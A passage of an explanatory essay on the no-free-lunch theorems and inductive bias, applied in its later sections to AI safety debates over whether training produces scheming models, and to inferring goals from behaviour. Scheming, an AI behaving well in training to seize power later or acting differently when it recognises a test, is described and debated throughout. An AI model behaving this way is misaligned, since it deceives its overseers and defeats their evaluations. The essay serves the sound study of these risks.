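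Defenders of the reply can answer that nobody can justify induction from nothing, and that demanding such a justification would also rule out every prediction in science. Anyone who gives even a small probability to shared structure among problems can learn from a good record, as the example of the kitchens showed. The record here also includes text, images, audio and tables, and most people would think a pattern found across such different sources is more likely to continue in a new one than a pattern found in only one of them. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a prior that treats the problems as related.

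### Does the reply refute the theorems?

The reply is consistent with the theorems. Goldblum and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Mingard and colleagues note that their three learners would do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets. Simple targets are such a tiny share of the total that even a large advantage on them barely affects the average.

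### Do the theorems matter when choosing a model?

Goldblum and colleagues are right that the theorems give no reason to prefer a specialized learner to a general one. Under the uniform average, both have the same expected error outside the training data. Anyone who recommends a specialized learner for medical scans therefore needs evidence about medical scans, which the theorems don't provide.

But the reply still depends on choosing an inductive bias, since it argues that a soft preference for simplicity suits a large group of problems. This is consistent with Wolpert's view that a learner succeeds when its assumptions fit the targets it is given. The claim that the theorems "should play no part" is therefore too strong if it means that builders can stop asking whether a model's assumptions suit their data. Goldblum and colleagues probably don't mean this, since they call the debate about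 inductive biases valid.

Mingard and colleagues study why large networks generalize at all. They separate this from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes, which they note is what practitioners mostly care about. A general preference for simplicity may explain why a network reaches 85% accuracy instead of guessing, without showing which design change would bring it to 90%. Experiments by Teney and colleagues suggest that weakening this preference helps on some tasks.

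### Does the match explain success or justify expecting it?

Suppose a diner has used the majority rule in 99 kitchens, and each cook's eight bowls were either all tasty or all bad. The match between the rule and the cooks explains the diner's success. This explanation is informative because it implies that the rule would have failed if each cook had made four tasty bowls and four bad ones. But it gives the diner no reason to expect the same kind of cook in the next kitchen.

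In the same way, the match can explain why networks have done well on many datasets, provided the simplicity of the data is measured independently. Mingard and colleagues also suggest that the success of networks across the sciences means their biases must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. This may be true, but it would be circular to explain that success by a structure inferred from it.

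We need a reason to think a new problem resembles the old ones before we can expect a learner to succeed on it. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss giving such reasons separately for each kind of data, which they regard as something of a retreat from a general principle of simplicity. Practitioners lose little by this. A hospital that has trained a network on last year's scans can label a random sample of this year's scans from the same machine and check whether the network still predicts the labels well, without having to decide whether the world as a whole is simple.

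## What do the theorems say about an AI system's behaviour outside its training data?

A hospital can check its network against a sample of this year's scans, but nobody can sample in advance every situation an AI system will face. AI safety researchers therefore want to predict from a system's training how it will act in untested situations. Several have used the no-free-lunch theorems, or the counting arguments behind them, and reached conflicting conclusions.

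### A test for explanations of learning

The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso used the theorems to create a quick test, which he calls the no-free-lunch razor, for explanations of why learning works. An explanation is wrong or incomplete if it includes no condition that the problem has to meet, because it would then apply equally to every target function, and no learner beats guessing on average across all of them.

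His example is the claim that neural networks predict well because they are universal approximators, which means that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This claim includes no condition on the target, and it applies just as well to the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, which predicted no better than guessing. A network that can represent the right function can also represent wrong ones that fit the same data, so the explanation must also cover why training finds the right one, perhaps with a condition such as "the target is simple in the way that networks favor".

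The test is easy to pass because the condition someone names doesn't have to be true. For example, someone could pass by falsely claiming that networks succeed because most real targets are parity functions.

No-free-lunch reasoning also applies to AI safety. Suppose we give a learner many examples of human judgments and want a proof that it will extend them correctly to every new case, or at least ask for help whenever it might be wrong. Without an assumption about human values, any answer about a new case might be wrong, so the learner would have to ask about every one. The plan may still work, since the same reasoning applies to recognizing cats, which neural networks do well, but any proof that it works must assume something about human values.

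### Do more goals lead to scheming?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument that many possible goals would lead an AI system to scheme, which means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in a game. A model that doesn't scheme gets a high reward only if its goal is close to what training rewards. The goal could be gold coins, something that almost always accompanies them in training, or the reward itself.

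A schemer's goal could be almost anything that extends beyond the current game, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible. If the model understands that it is in training and that doing well now will help it pursue this goal later, it has a reason to collect coins. So more goals are compatible with scheming than with collecting coins sincerely. Carlsmith uses the name "strict counting argument" for the inference that training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

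Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker version of the counting argument, because training may favor one kind of model over another. In his analogy, Bob may prefer Mexican food even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith's "hazy counting argument" is only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Overall, he estimates a roughly 25% probability that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is capable enough to scheme.

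### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalize. They use an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 problems. The number of functions that fit the training set is therefore

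19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

The counting fact implies that a function picked at random from these gets about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. But trained networks can learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These networks had almost perfect accuracy on the training data but did about as well as guessing on new data. Ordinary training, with the same space of possible networks, produced one with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

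Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule to give every possibility equal probability if we have no reason to favor any. They also object to treating a goal as a separate part of a model that training could fill with any content. In their view, "goal" is a label that people apply to patterns of behavior, so training doesn't pick from a list of goals. They put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

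Their addition example is a good refutation of the strict counting argument, which needs the same equal weighting as Wolpert's uniform average but gives no reason to expect it of real training. The example is weaker against the hazy version. We know that training avoids the bad addition functions because we can test the network on new problems, but a schemer would pass a test of this kind, since it also behaves well on new examples that resemble its training. Belrose and Pope claim that training only has to produce good behavior in the situations a system is likely to encounter. A comment on the essay points out that training selects for good behavior in the situations that occur during training, which may differ from those the system encounters later.

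The failure of an argument for scheming is also not enough to support the 0.1% estimate. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence that scheming is unlikely, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reasonable point, but the experiments on this tendency mostly used small networks, and Belrose and Pope leave a detailed treatment to later work.

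### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who defends a version of the counting argument, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce each function, because many of them can produce the same function.

Another comment on the essay gives an example, which we can complete with some arithmetic. Suppose a network is like a one-megabyte computer file (eight million bits), and any part of the file the program doesn't use can contain anything. If a table of memorized sums takes up half the file, four million bits remain free, so 2^4,000,000 files contain that table. A program that does the addition might take 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 free, so it appears in 2^3,992,000 times as many files as the table. By this count, we should expect networks to generalize, which agrees with the evidence that random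 networks favor simple functions.

So the addition example doesn't refute a count that uses the right weights. But anyone using such a count has to show that schemers get more weight than other models, which is an empirical claim about how networks represent goals. Hubinger accepts that he has no "airtight mathematical argument" and that many of his assumptions could be wrong, though he considers the style of reasoning sound.

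### How much could the weights matter?

An estimate by Carlsmith helps show what such a count would depend on. He supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, concepts that could serve as goals, so pointing to an average one takes about 50 bits. At one bit per weight, that is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion weights, so he doubts that a preference for simple goals would have much effect.

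A saving of 50 bits is a tiny share of the model's capacity, but it could be decisive if each extra bit halves a model's probability, as in the universal prior. Suppose every concept would work as a schemer's goal, only one goal leads to sincere good behavior, and scheming takes some extra machinery. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out from its goal that it needs to do well in training, and has to keep checking whether it is time to act.

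If this machinery takes s bits, each schemer has a weight of 2^−(50+s). There are 2⁵⁰ of them, so together they have a weight of 2⁻ˢ. The comparison depends on s and on how many bits it takes to point to the sincere goal:

| Bits to point to the sincere goal | Bits for the machinery of scheming | More probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | A schemer, by a factor of a million |
| 50 | 70 | A sincere model, by a factor of a million |
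| 10 | 30 | A sincere model, by a factor of a million |

In the last row, training has made the rewarded goal unusually easy to point to. Carlsmith notes that if goals that are prominent during training were simpler for a model to pursue, this would favor the rewarded goal too, but he hasn't heard strong arguments that they are. No one in this dispute has measured any of these quantities in a real network, and gradient descent may not follow this prior anyway.

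### The dispute since 2025

People discussed the question again in comments posted after GPT-5's release in 2025. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting possible goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. Since most lottery tickets lose, a given ticket will probably lose, but this inference is valid only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible values for its chance of heads are wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 60%.

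Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are closely linked, because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free and so covers many complete programs. He imagines a program that begins with "the goal is" and takes its goal from the random bits that follow. This program is shorter than one that names helpfulness as the goal, and nearly every goal it could end up with is bad. The reviewer, who had praised the essay, lowered their rating of it because of this reply.

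The reviewer also mentioned a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this, although an enormous number of other behaviors would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that a program this limited couldn't have schemed, so the success of the fix is little evidence about a system that can. He accepted that scheming requires extra computation, which makes it less likely, but thought the effect might be extremely small.

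*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) attacks the choice of what to count, using a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

- It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random.
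- It is 1/2 if we choose a radius at random and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius.
- It is 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The post argues that a uniform count over goals has the same problem, because nobody knows that training samples goals uniformly. A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any probability distribution over AI systems that wasn't deliberately chosen to favour them. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train these systems.

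Counting the functions that fit the training data seems to show that an AI system's good behaviour outside that data needs an explanation. A well-understood training process might supply one, but we can't tell from the size of the count alone whether it will.

### Inferring goals from behavior

Another approach is to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Researchers do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function, a list of how much the agent values each action in each situation. They mostly hope to use it on people, so that AI systems can learn what people want.

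Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't determine an agent's reward function if we don't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. A pair fits the observed behavior π if p(R) = π. For every behavior π and every reward function R, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

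Suppose a diner chooses between a hot and a cold bowl of oatmeal every morning and always takes the hot one. With two possible preferences and four possible planners, there are eight pairs:

| Planner | Choice if the diner prefers hot | Choice if the diner prefers cold |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the preferred bowl | Hot | Cold |
| Takes the other bowl | Cold | Hot |
| Always takes the hot bowl | Hot | Hot |
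| Always takes the cold bowl | Cold | Cold |

Four pairs produce the observed behavior, two for each preference. Observing more mornings would not help, since all four predict the hot bowl every time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so this problem remains even when there is no unseen behavior left to predict.

Acting on a wrong guess can do harm. Suppose the diner values the preferred bowl at 1 and the other at −1, and an assistant has to serve breakfast. If the assistant always serves the hot bowl, the diner loses either nothing or 2 points a day, depending on the preference. If it tosses a coin instead, the average loss is 1 point a day whichever bowl the diner prefers. No method can guarantee a smaller average loss than this, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of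 this form by Everitt and colleagues.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

The no-free-lunch theorems usually lose their force once we assume that simple targets are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remedy fails here. They measure a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity and point to three absurd pairs that fit any behavior:

- The agent values nothing and has a planner that always produces the observed behavior.
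- The agent values doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action it values most.
- The agent dislikes doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action it dislikes most.

None of the absurd pairs is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behavior. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function produces the behavior, so a few extra bits turn a program for the pair into a program for the behavior. A few more bits turn that program into one for any of the absurd pairs.

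Simplicity also does little to separate a reasonable pair of planner and values from its opposite. If we reverse all the agent's values and also make the planner reverse any values it receives, the two changes cancel and the behavior stays the same. The diner who likes hot oatmeal and chooses well becomes a diner who hates it and always chooses badly. Describing both reversals takes only a few bits. A ten-bit difference would make the simpler pair about 1,000 times as probable under the universal prior, but no observation could increase this advantage. An absurd pair may also be more probable than either.

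These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that some languages would give the right pair the shortest program, so they assume a "reasonable" language that can express operations like reversal briefly. They only conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human errors are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and their answers may depend on the order of the questions.

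The conjecture is less convincing for agents that make few mistakes. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a chess program whose moves would fill a giant table, though "trying to win" is a much shorter description. For such a program, a good planner with the goal of winning may be among the simplest pairs of planner and goal. The opposite pair, a planner that always plans badly with the goal of losing, would still be nearly as simple.

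Most answers to the theorem add an assumption about the planner. Some researchers assume the planner makes particular errors, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the agent's preferences together with the size of those errors. Others start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the data, an approach Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try.

Assumptions like these can support strong conclusions. If the diner takes the preferred bowl 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, and both preferences are equally likely at first, ten hot bowls in a row make a preference for hot about 3.5 billion times as probable as a preference for cold. But if the diner prefers cold and takes the hot bowl out of habit, the same calculation supports the wrong answer just as strongly.

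Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they include judgments about what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what others want, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. An AI system would need similar ones to infer our preferences. Because the theorem applies to any agent, we would also need them to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour.

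### From training to new situations

Suppose a model has behaved well in a million training situations and will face 20 new ones. If it could behave well or badly in each, all 2²⁰ combinations are compatible with its record. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't by itself determine what any model will do elsewhere, whatever the training method.

Under the uniform average, the probability that the model behaves well in all 20 situations is about one in a million. This isn't a forecast, because the theorems don't favor either good or bad behaviour. The same calculation gives the network that learned addition a one in 20,000 chance on each new problem, and it does far better than that. Its success depended on a match between the target and the network's bias, so it doesn't show that the model will behave well.

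To predict the model's behaviour in new situations, we need evidence about which functions its training favours, or tests in those situations. Such tests are informative if the tested cases are a fair sample of the ones that matter. The sample would not be fair if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it.
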